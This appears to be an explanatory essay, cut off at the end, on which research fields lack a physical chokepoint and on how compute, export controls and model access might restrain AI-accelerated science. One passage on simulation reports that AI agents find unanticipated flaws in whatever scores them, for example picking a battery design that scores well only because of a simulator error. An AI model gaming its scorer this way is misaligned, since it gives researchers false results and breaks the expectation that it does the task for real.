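# Sciences without a physical chokepoint: mathematics, cryptanalysis, data analysis and AI research

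## What a physical chokepoint is

A physical chokepoint is a material step that a line of research cannot avoid and that an authority can see and block. Examples can include the use of a reactor, a particle accelerator or a laboratory equipped for dangerous pathogens. For decades, governments have used such steps to hold back work they thought dangerous or too expensive, without having to control what scientists thought or wrote. Mathematics is the clearest example of research that reaches its conclusions by reasoning and computation alone. The search for weaknesses in ciphers, the analysis of data already collected and much of AI research resemble it to varying degrees. AI systems now do a growing share of the reasoning in these fields, which makes it more important to know what, if anything, could still slow the research.

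Uranium enrichment has a clear physical chokepoint, while mathematical proof has almost none. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that bombs and most reactors depend on, and enrichment raises that share. Bunn (2021) explains in *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards* that substantial enrichment takes hundreds or thousands of centrifuges connected in "cascades". Inspectors can count centrifuges and put seals on them.

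A proof requires a reasoner and a way to write the argument down. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes Riemann's famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had made the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so Alpöge released only code, about 17 million lines for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formally written proof. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. The work used computers, but it used no controlled material and no plant that an inspector would recognise as a site for this work.

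### Where matter enters research

A line of research passes through five stages. Someone asks a question, someone has an idea that might answer it, someone tests the idea, other researchers accept the conclusion, and someone uses it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an article on AI agents in science, divides the middle of this sequence similarly, into ideation, the search for the best candidate solution, and validation.

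An outsider can rarely withhold anything material at the first two stages, asking a question and forming an idea. A question needs no materials, and an idea requires only a brain or a computer and whatever other people have published. Testing the idea usually does require something physical. An AI agent may rank one molecular structure above every rival as a catalyst, but a chemist still has to make the catalyst and measure it at the bench, and whoever controls the bench can refuse access. The same holds for physics. Scientific American's *Don't Panic. AI Isn't Coming to End Scientific Exploration*, an opinion article, argues that pure logic cannot reveal the nature of dark matter, the unseen substance that makes up most of the matter in the universe, because the evidence has to come from a physical detector.

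Acceptance of a result depends on physical resources mostly indirectly. Other laboratories may want to repeat an experiment before they accept its conclusion, which stays provisional if they cannot get the equipment. The last stage often requires physical materials again, since weapons and drugs are physical products. To test and accept a mathematical proof, researchers need only read it or check it with a program like Lean.

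### Four conditions

Most material inputs to research are useless as chokepoints. Mathematicians use chalk, and nobody could restrain mathematics by rationing it. A step has to meet four conditions:

1. It is necessary. No other route leads to the same result.
2. The input is scarce, so that researchers cannot make it themselves or buy it anywhere.
3. Its use is visible to someone outside the project.
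4. Someone is in a position to refuse it, and the refusal holds.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list for AI. It argues that governments can regulate computing hardware more easily than the other ingredients of AI because hardware is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms make it. Detectability is the third condition above and excludability the fourth, while the small number of firms is one source of scarcity. Quantifiability is a useful addition because a regulator who can measure an input can set a threshold and leave small users alone. The paper treats necessity separately, as a fact about how much the most capable models depend on hardware. Necessity belongs on the list as its own condition because even a perfect register of an input does not restrain researchers who can do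 without it.

### Fissile material

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the two usual materials for a nuclear bomb, come about as close as anything to meeting the four conditions. There is little dispute that they meet the necessity condition. Producing the material took more than 90% of the effort of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the Second World War. Bunn judges that with enough of it, most states and even some terrorist groups could make at least a crude bomb. Matthew L. Wald, writing in the *Breakthrough Journal*, also says that the difficulty today is getting the material, since the physics dates from the 1940s.

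Making nuclear weapons is limited more by access to production plants than by the amount of metal required. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. Its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Few states without nuclear weapons have the plants to produce these small amounts. There are also fairly few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and weapons uses) on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states.

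Keeping nuclear material visible takes constant work. Inspectors check a state's accounts of its material against what they find, apply seals, review surveillance records and take environmental samples. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In April 2021, according to Anna Erickson of Georgia Tech, inspectors verified that Iran was feeding uranium into centrifuges set up to enrich it from 5% to 60%, closer to the 90% used in weapons. Inspectors also have to detect misuse quickly, because the IAEA estimates that a state that has prepared everything else needs only 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, compared with 3 to 12 months if it starts from uranium below 20%.

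This is also the condition most likely to fail. Bunn points out that a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year could fit in a single building and draw less power than a typical supermarket, and outsiders identified a North Korean plant only when the American scientist Siegfried Hecker visited it. Laser enrichment may make plants even easier to hide. Its developers advertised a smaller plant that would use less energy than centrifuges, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. Inspectors also see only what a state lets them see. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025 and has never let the IAEA inspect it. By November 2026 the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

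Refusing to sell works best against a state that has to buy. Under the suppliers' guidelines, exporters attach conditions such as IAEA safeguards to sales of listed materials and equipment, and can decline to sell. They can't use these controls to stop a state with its own enrichment plant from making bomb material whenever it chooses. The United States and Israel responded to that problem by bombing Iran in June 2025 and again in the war that began on February 28, 2026. WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that before that war Iran held uranium a short technical step from weapons grade. Force was an option only because enrichment happens at particular sites. Using it also reduced what inspectors can see, since Iran has not let them return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

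Even the nuclear regime, the model case, does not stop everyone. Sastry and colleagues still give it some credit for the low number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. It seems fair to judge other fields by the same standard, so a chokepoint can be worth having if it delays most of the people who want to get past it.

### A particle accelerator

An accelerator meets the conditions more easily. To study collisions at higher energies than existing machines can reach, physicists have to build a bigger machine. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wants to build the Future Circular Collider as a successor to its Large Hadron Collider. It would cost about 16 billion euros, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), and nobody could build it in secret.

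Colliders differ most from uranium in how they can be refused: a collider project stops unless governments agree to pay, so nobody needs to forbid it or inspect anything, whereas a state with its own centrifuges carries on until somebody stops it. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator then under construction in Texas. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that many physicists at Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory, were still quietly sad a few years later. CERN's project could also fail for lack of government support. According to Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, the science is settled but the funding is not.

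### Stopping a discovery and stopping its use

Controlling a science can mean preventing a discovery, as cancelling a collider does, or preventing the use of what is already known. Blocking a sale of centrifuge parts in 2026 does the second, since physicists have known since 1945 that a fission bomb works. People who talk about "controlling" a science often conflate the two, but either can be prevented without the other.

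Little prevents people from making discoveries in nuclear bomb design today, but it is much harder to put those discoveries to use. Anyone can copy a drawing, but Sastry and colleagues point to historical cases in which a country had access to weapon-design information and still could not get a bomb because it lacked the material.

AI models reverse this pattern, and explaining why requires a few terms. Compute is computing power, which engineers measure in operations performed or in chips and hours. The usual unit for large computations is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training is the computation that builds an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until they fit a body of data. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. Training the most capable models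 takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, while running a single copy takes relatively little compute. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes the weights, a person with moderate expertise can use the model without repeating the expensive training, so very little of the material barrier remains. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious parallel to this in the nuclear case.

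In some cases there is no physical barrier to either discovery or use. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Discovering RSA had required no special equipment, and using it required only an ordinary computer.

A control on the use of a discovery can wait until people know what the discovery is good for, and it leaves harmless applications alone. A control on discovery itself has to act earlier, on a guess, and it denies the result to people who would have used it for defence. But where use has no chokepoint, discovery is the last stage at which a refusal could work.

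### Why cheap reasoning raises the question

For most of the history of science, thinking was slow enough to hold back research by itself. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own hypothesis ranked first. This account comes from the company that makes the agent, and a single case doesn't establish how often it succeeds. The case does show that finding a hypothesis became faster, but the agent didn't prove the hypothesis, and Penadés's team had spent those years trying to do both.

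In a second example from Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. Tests on live human liver cells found no benefit from either of Peltz's choices, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Nobody could have told which drugs worked without these tests, which were the expensive part of the research.

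Suppose one project takes four years of thinking and one year of lab work, and another takes five years of thinking alone. If machines make the thinking a hundred times faster, the first project still takes a little over a year, but the second takes less than three weeks. Whoever controls the lab used to control a fifth of the first project's schedule and now controls nearly all of it. Anyone who might want to intervene in the second project has lost almost all the time they had to notice it.

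In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Ran Blekhman lists what stays slow in biology: cell lines have to grow, breeding mice of the right genotype takes many months, and shared instruments have waiting lists. Ethics boards, animal-care committees and biosafety offices also add months. Nearly all of these bodies review research only because it involves a patient, an animal or a pathogen, so research without a material step avoids most of this oversight.

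Abundant reasoning can also weaken a chokepoint, so a material step that is necessary today may not remain necessary. By 2018 researchers had confirmed the structures of only about 150,000 of the roughly 200 million proteins in genetic databases. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then calculated structures for the rest with high accuracy, though with weak spots in regions that matter for drug design. For many purposes, computation replaced a step that had required a laboratory.

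### What could take the place of a chokepoint

When research needs no laboratory or plant, an outsider has few ways to stop it, slow it or set conditions on it. Governments can limit compute, which treats the computer that does the reasoning as the material step. Developers can restrict who uses their strongest models, as long as they keep the weights private. Holders of sensitive datasets, such as genomic records, can admit only approved users. Researchers who find something dangerous can keep it secret, although others may rediscover it. Legislatures can forbid or license the research itself, but such laws are much harder to enforce across borders. For some research there may be no means of control at all, because one person with an open-weight model and an ordinary computer can complete it without anyone's permission.

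## Sorting fields by how much their conclusions depend on experiments

Before asking which means of control suits a field, it helps to know the field's experiment dependence, the degree to which its conclusions need new physical measurements before other researchers can accept them. Three questions give a rough idea of it. What settles a disputed claim? Does settling it take new measurements, or are existing ones enough? What is the least money and time a sufficient test would take?

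### What settles a dispute

Mathematicians settle a dispute with a proof, which anyone can check for a faulty step. Particle physicists have to count collisions, even when they have a good theoretical argument. Up to thirty million collisions a second occur in the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, so unlikely coincidences are common. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) explains that this is why physicists do not announce a new particle until the signal reaches "five sigma", or 99.99994% confidence.

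Spescha (2026) points out in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* that a working machine ends the discussion among engineers, even if nobody expected it to work, and gives early aircraft as an example. Spescha contrasts this with the statistical analysis of existing data. A regression always produces a result, and the computer gives no error message when the researcher has picked the wrong model. Much of social science has this problem. A test there can take little time and money and still leave the dispute open, so the relevant measure is the time and money needed for a test that other researchers would accept as sufficient.

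### Old measurements and new ones

Fields that rest on measured data can still differ in how easily an outsider could stop them. Once a researcher has a copy of the data, the owner of the laboratory has nothing left to withhold. For example, AI agents have found a new enzyme system by searching existing DNA databases. The measurements may still have taken enormous effort. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that the data behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took about 100,000 PhD-years to produce. AI weather forecasts similarly draw on more than fifty years of work on simulators and on ways of feeding sensor data into them.

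Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, consider whether AI systems could avoid experiments altogether by forming and testing hypotheses on past records. They conclude that such records establish correlations, not causes, and can't reliably predict what will happen under new conditions unless the researcher adds restrictive assumptions. Suppose hospital records show that patients on a drug live longer. The drug may help, or doctors may have given it to healthier patients. More of the same records may not settle which explanation is right, but a trial that assigns the drug at random can.

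### What a sufficient test costs

In Spescha's examples, a test takes almost no time for a software algorithm, hours or days in chemistry, years for a randomised medical trial, and decades for some experiments in particle physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a world expert could do a typical research calculation in theoretical physics in about a day or less.

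The cost of experiments varies at least as much. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025), Duraisamy mentions $10 billion telescopes, which is roughly what the James Webb Space Telescope cost. That is not far below the cost of CERN's 16-billion-euro collider. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market, including the cost of capital. A single protein crystallography experiment, which works out a protein's structure from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, might take months and cost thousands of dollars, according to Duraisamy. These costs also change over time. Sequencing a human genome has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude, while the cost of developing an approved drug in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation.

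| Field | What settles a dispute | New measurements? | Cheapest sufficient test | Source for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider physics | A five-sigma signal in a detector | Yes, often from a new machine | Up to decades from planning to result | Spescha |
| Clinical trials | A comparison of patients assigned at random | Yes | Often years | Spescha |
| Bench biology | An experiment that other laboratories can repeat | Usually | Sometimes months and thousands of dollars | Duraisamy |
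| Chemistry | Making the substance and measuring it | Usually | Often hours or days | Spescha |
| Observational astronomy | Observations of a universe that nobody can rerun | Often, though archives sometimes suffice | Computer time if the data exist; up to $10 billion for a new telescope | Duraisamy |
| Theoretical physics | A calculation, for what a theory implies | No, until someone asks whether the theory is true | About a day of an expert's time | Chandra and colleagues |
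| Computer science | Running the program, or a proof | Rarely | Near-instant for many algorithms | Spescha |
| Mathematics | A proof | No | Milliseconds for some proofs | Duraisamy |

The order is approximate. Astronomy is particularly hard to place because archived data can answer some questions at almost no cost, while others may need a new telescope. Some tests in computer science are also expensive, such as experiments on AI models, but they run on computers and don't measure anything in nature.

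Equipment spending alone can't replace the table, because it doesn't show how much a field's conclusions depend on measurements. American universities spent $3.26 billion on research equipment in fiscal year 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures for equipment*. Computer and information sciences accounted for $134 million of this, and the geosciences, together with atmospheric and ocean sciences, for $149 million. The two groups also had similar total research spending in fiscal year 2024, at $3.96 billion and $4.41 billion respectively, according to the same agency's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. Yet the second group studies the Earth, while computer and information scientists can do most of their work without measuring anything outside a computer.

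### How much faster a field can go

Experiment dependence limits how much a field can gain from faster reasoning, and a short formula shows by how much. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into physical work, and let k be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. If the project used to take one unit of time, the physical work still takes s, and the rest now takes (1 − s)/k. So the project speeds up by a factor of

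1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the original 1967 version, which concerns the speed-up from adding processors to a computer when part of a task has to run in sequence. The speed-up stays below 1/s, however large k becomes.

A ten-year drug project with nine years of trials has s = 0.9. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the project would still take nine years, a speedup of 1.11 times. If physical work fills 1% of the time in another field and AI does the rest a hundred times faster, then s = 0.01 and k = 100. The speedup is 1/(0.01 + 0.0099), or about 50, which would shorten ten years of work to about ten weeks.

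An outsider who wants to slow these two projects would need a different tool for each. If someone halved k from 100 to 50, perhaps by rationing computers or access to the best models, the drug project would finish about four days later, while the other project would take 109 days instead of 73. Limits on AI itself matter most where s is close to zero, and these are the same fields that have no laboratory to close. Achieving a high k can also be expensive. Tomašev and colleagues describe the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as fairly capital-intensive.

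Good estimates of s are scarce. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, and about 73% of that time went on tasks the survey classed as cognitive. Taken at face value, this puts s at 0.27 and the ceiling at a little under four times. But these tasks include ethics approval and publication, which involve a lot of waiting. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on each review. Faster reasoning does not shorten that wait unless journals change how they work.

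Duraisamy makes cruder guesses for whole fields. In commercial aviation, perhaps 30% of what holds back progress is work that AI could speed up, which caps the overall gain at about 1.4 times. For pure mathematics the guess is 90%, which caps the gain at ten times. But the remaining 10% of mathematics isn't physical work, so that share could shrink without running into a physical limit. The guesses also date from November 2025, before most of the AI proofs of 2026.

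### What the formula leaves out

Physical work can speed up too. Hebenstreit and colleagues model a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological waiting that nobody can shorten. Making the cognitive work 100 times faster cuts the project to 12.2 months. If robots also make the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, most of it spent waiting for cells or animals. Seven of the eight researchers thought the assumed speedup in carrying out experiments was too high.

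Some robotic laboratories already report larger gains than this. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* But this speed is useful only if the tests are still sufficient to support the conclusions. A 2023 paper that reported dozens of new materials from the A-Lab later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new.

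The formula also assumes that each stage waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI agents in hardware design, uses the same arithmetic but warns that real workflows are not serial. People can also use extra speed to do more work in the same time, a point *The Novelty Bottleneck* credits to Gustafson's law of 1988. A drug company whose trials still take nine years might prepare twenty candidates for trials in the time it used to take to prepare two, though no single drug would arrive sooner.

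Better choice of experiments is probably the most important omission. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model a team that tests candidate molecules one at a time until one works. If each candidate has a probability γ of success, the team needs 1/γ tests on average. An AI model that raises γ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 cuts the expected number of tests from 100 to 10, even though each test takes as long as before. One can add this to the formula by dividing s by m, the factor by which the number of tests falls:

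1 / (s/m + (1 − s)/k)

With s = 0.9, k = 100 and m = 10, the project goes about eleven times faster, compared with at most 1.11 times under the original formula. The difference comes entirely from doing fewer experiments.

For the ten-year drug project, however, m may not be much above one. The nine years are trials of a single drug, and a better drug would still have to be tested on people. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that recruiting 1,000 patients across ten sites and satisfying unclear regulations take time however good the drug is. It also considers the counter-argument that trials might become a formality if AI produced drugs that were almost certain to work. This could happen eventually, but regulators would need a reason to believe that the drugs were that reliable, and the obvious one is a long record of AI predictions that trials had confirmed.

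### One field, several positions

Theoretical physics has one row in the table, but it includes several kinds of work, some of which depend on experiments much more than others. Chandra and colleagues tested AI agents on one of these kinds. They asked experts for research calculations whose answers were unpublished and hard to guess, collected 50, and gave them to the agents without hints. Most were what the team calls "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend an existing result.

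With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly for a total of $116, or about $2.30 a problem. Without the web, it answered 46. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 27 with the web and 25 without, at about 75 cents a problem. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each setting, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two models is large.

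Chandra and colleagues at first counted several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The experts could settle these disagreements over research results by recalculating, without using an instrument.

One of the problems is to calculate how often axions, hypothetical particles that physicists have not detected, would turn into light inside a solid material. An agent can work this out from the theory for a few dollars. Finding out whether axions exist requires detectors, as does finding out what dark matter is. Observation can come long after prediction. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first observed them in 2015, using two detectors with arms four kilometres long.

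Constructing theories and deciding which questions to ask of them falls between calculating and measuring. Chandra and colleagues regard this as the field's main work. In their experience, current agents are not good at it because they focus on details that a physicist would find uninteresting and rarely switch to a more tractable problem when the original proves too hard. As of October 2026, agents working alone had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. This limit seems to come from the agents' present abilities rather than a shortage of equipment, so a lack of laboratory access would not hold back better agents.

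More theories would not necessarily mean more knowledge. Spescha notes that some areas of particle physics have accumulated a great many theories over decades without relevant new data. Faster theorising would add to them, but whoever funds colliders would still determine when any could be ruled out.

Experimental physics is just as uneven. Smidt describes condensed matter physicists who grow crystals a few milligrams at a time, and whose bottleneck may be getting a few hours at a synchrotron, a machine that accelerates electrons around a ring to produce intense X-rays. A control aimed at "physics" would severely restrict some physicists and not affect others, so it makes more sense to sort individual questions than whole disciplines.

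### Fields that move

Nuclear weapons design became less dependent on experiments after 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing. Until then, American designers who doubted whether a weapon would work could test it by exploding one. Afterwards the weapons laboratories had to judge ageing warheads without exploding them, and computer simulation took over part of the work. The laboratories already used simulation. Smidt recalls that scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, invented early Monte Carlo methods, which simulate a process by random sampling, to follow neutrons through fission reactions.

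Designers could compare the simulations with records from more than a thousand past explosions. Where the records were not enough, the laboratories have done new experiments. Some use high explosives to compress plutonium in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Others use powerful lasers to recreate, for an instant, some of the conditions inside an exploding weapon.

The United States gave up one very visible physical step and kept several smaller ones. It could do this because it had data from earlier tests to check its software against. A country with equally good computers and no test records could write similar software, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether the software was right, at least for advanced designs.

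### Can simulation replace most experiments?

Some people expect many fields to make a similar move, and to go much further. They think superintelligent systems will design better experiments, need fewer measurements and simulate the ones they cannot make, a view that Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes and disputes. If they are right, the fields at the top of the table will move towards the bottom, and laboratories will lose much of their value as chokepoints.

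Spescha reports that engineers can now simulate most of their trials and, because simulated trials are cheap and run in parallel, can try nearly anything they think of. For molecules and crystals, Smidt describes neural networks that learn from quantum-mechanical calculations and then approximate them orders of magnitude faster. Researchers can use these networks to simulate systems thousands of times larger, or for much longer, than before.

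The usual reply is that somebody has to check the simulator. Spescha adds that the final decision still depends on tests of the physical prototype. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters to reduce the number of experiments, but warn against treating them as like-for-like replacements. They particularly worry about AI agents, which are good at finding unanticipated flaws in whatever scores them. An agent told to find the best battery in a simulator may choose a design that scores well only because of an error in the simulator.

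A search for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air illustrates the difficulty. A team from Meta and Georgia Tech ran 40 million quantum chemistry simulations and used them to build a model for screening metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of metal ions and organic molecules. According to Agrawal and colleagues, critics found problems with how well the proposed materials would bind carbon dioxide. One of the researchers replied that the team had never set out to identify new materials conclusively. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the simulations had produced only a list of unconfirmed candidates.

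Simulations can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Chemists and physicists rely heavily on density functional theory, an approximate way to solve the equations for electrons in matter. Smidt reports that independent programs for it agree very closely when researchers use them carefully. Yet the standard methods all underestimate the band gap, which determines how a material conducts electricity. Researchers can allow for this because they know which results to distrust, and it is hard to see how they could have learned that without measuring real materials. At the Large Hadron Collider, similarly, physicists train many of their AI models on simulated data and then keep checking and retraining them on real collisions.

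Simulation may well replace most experiments by number, because many test small variations on something researchers have already measured, where simulators are easiest to trust. It is much less likely to replace experiments on unfamiliar materials, organisms or conditions, where nobody yet knows whether the simulator is right. Laboratories would then remain a chokepoint for the most novel work but not for routine work. This change would be hard to reverse, because once someone has validated a simulator for a given purpose and released it, anyone with a copy can skip the experiments it replaces, much as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the training.

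## Limiting computing power and access to the strongest models

Compute is the nearest substitute for a physical chokepoint in research that needs no laboratory. Limits on chips slow the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones. Limits on access to a model become less effective once someone releases a comparable open-weight model.

### Why compute comes closest

Sastry and colleagues begin their case for controlling compute by arguing that it can be detected, mostly because of the size of the facilities. The largest AI data centres cover as much ground as several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips often used as a unit of AI computing capacity, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. In 2023, only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the class above 100 megawatts.

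Chips are excludable because people must own or rent them to use them, and an owner can cut off a renter. By contrast, anyone who publishes data or algorithms loses control of them. Chips are quantifiable because engineers can state their speed, memory and communication bandwidth in standard units. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

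Chips are still harder to control than plutonium because they are general-purpose. An inspector may find a data centre without learning what its computers are calculating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A cloud provider can do better with data from inside the data centre. Classifiers using data on power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

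Computing power also only partly meets the necessity condition. Developers of the most capable models need enormous amounts of it, and the amount used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. But a researcher who only uses a finished model may need very little.

### Controls on chips and on training

Governments have adopted or proposed several controls on compute, which apply at different stages.

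| Control | What triggers it | Stage it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Sending advanced chips to listed countries, or to firms based there | Getting the hardware, before training or inference | In force since October 2022, with many changes |
| EU training threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Training | In force |
| US training threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | Training | Revoked in January 2025 |
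| US cloud customer checks | A foreign customer renting servers | Renting, mainly for training | Proposed in January 2024, not enacted as of March 2025 |
| US remote-access rule | Supplying chips to a data centre that serves certain foreign companies on a large scale | Training and inference on rented chips | In force since November 19, 2026 |

Export controls act earliest, since a developer without chips cannot train or run a model. They also change often. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would deny licences to send Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began deciding case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must show, for example, that the processing power they send will not exceed half of what American customers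 receive, and describe how the buyer will keep military users from logging in remotely, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered firms need licences even for chips they receive in other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Developers may continue training a model after it crosses a compute threshold. In the European Union, they must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The revoked American order required developers to notify the government, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. All these regimes have relied on developers' self-reported figures.

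Developers can also get around a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute for inference, which needs no extra training. A capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many times. No current threshold includes that extra inference compute.

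A proposed American rule would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report transactions that could allow a customer to train a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A weaker bill, introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Even if checks were mandatory, a customer refused by one provider could split the work among several others, and no single provider would see the total.

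### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, American export controls did not cover renting computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed, which filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

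Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule adds together the compute of data centres that share resources as a single system, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among them. Data centres that already provide this much compute have 90 days to get a licence.

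The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also formally removes an export control on model weights, which came from a January 2025 regulation that BIS had already said it would not enforce. The United States has therefore extended its controls on chip use while dropping its control on model exports.

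The refusals depend heavily on politics. BIS loosened one part of its policy in January and tightened another in November. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing it.

The main weakness of these controls as a way to restrain a science is that they rarely depend on what someone is researching. The biological threshold was an exception, as are the bans on military and weapons uses. Otherwise a Chinese company faces the same rules whether it wants to study prime numbers or design a drug, and an American company can do either without a licence.

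### Why inference is harder to limit

A large training run is a single computation in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results for weeks or months, so the chips usually have to be close together on very fast connections. This requires a large site, a lot of power and a customer with a large budget. Only a few organisations in the world fit this description, so officials can watch them individually.

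Inference can require far fewer chips than training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen. The work is also easy to divide. If a researcher asks a model to attempt a proof a thousand times, the attempts can run in different buildings or on different days because they don't need to communicate. A popular chatbot is easy to find because serving thousands of customers at once requires a large data centre, which a research project with one customer doesn't need.

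The computation is also hard to identify. Inference made up most AI computing years ago, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its machine-learning work. A provider looking for one kind of research would have to search an enormous number of short requests, many of them sent by software. Ansari notes that such a search raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs, because it means looking at what individual people ask.

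### What $100,000 of computing looks like

Suppose a research project needs $100,000 of computing, which is about what Anthropic reported as the usage cost of an AI-found attack on a proposed signature scheme, HAWK. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the budget buys

$100,000 / $2.50 = 40,000 chip-hours

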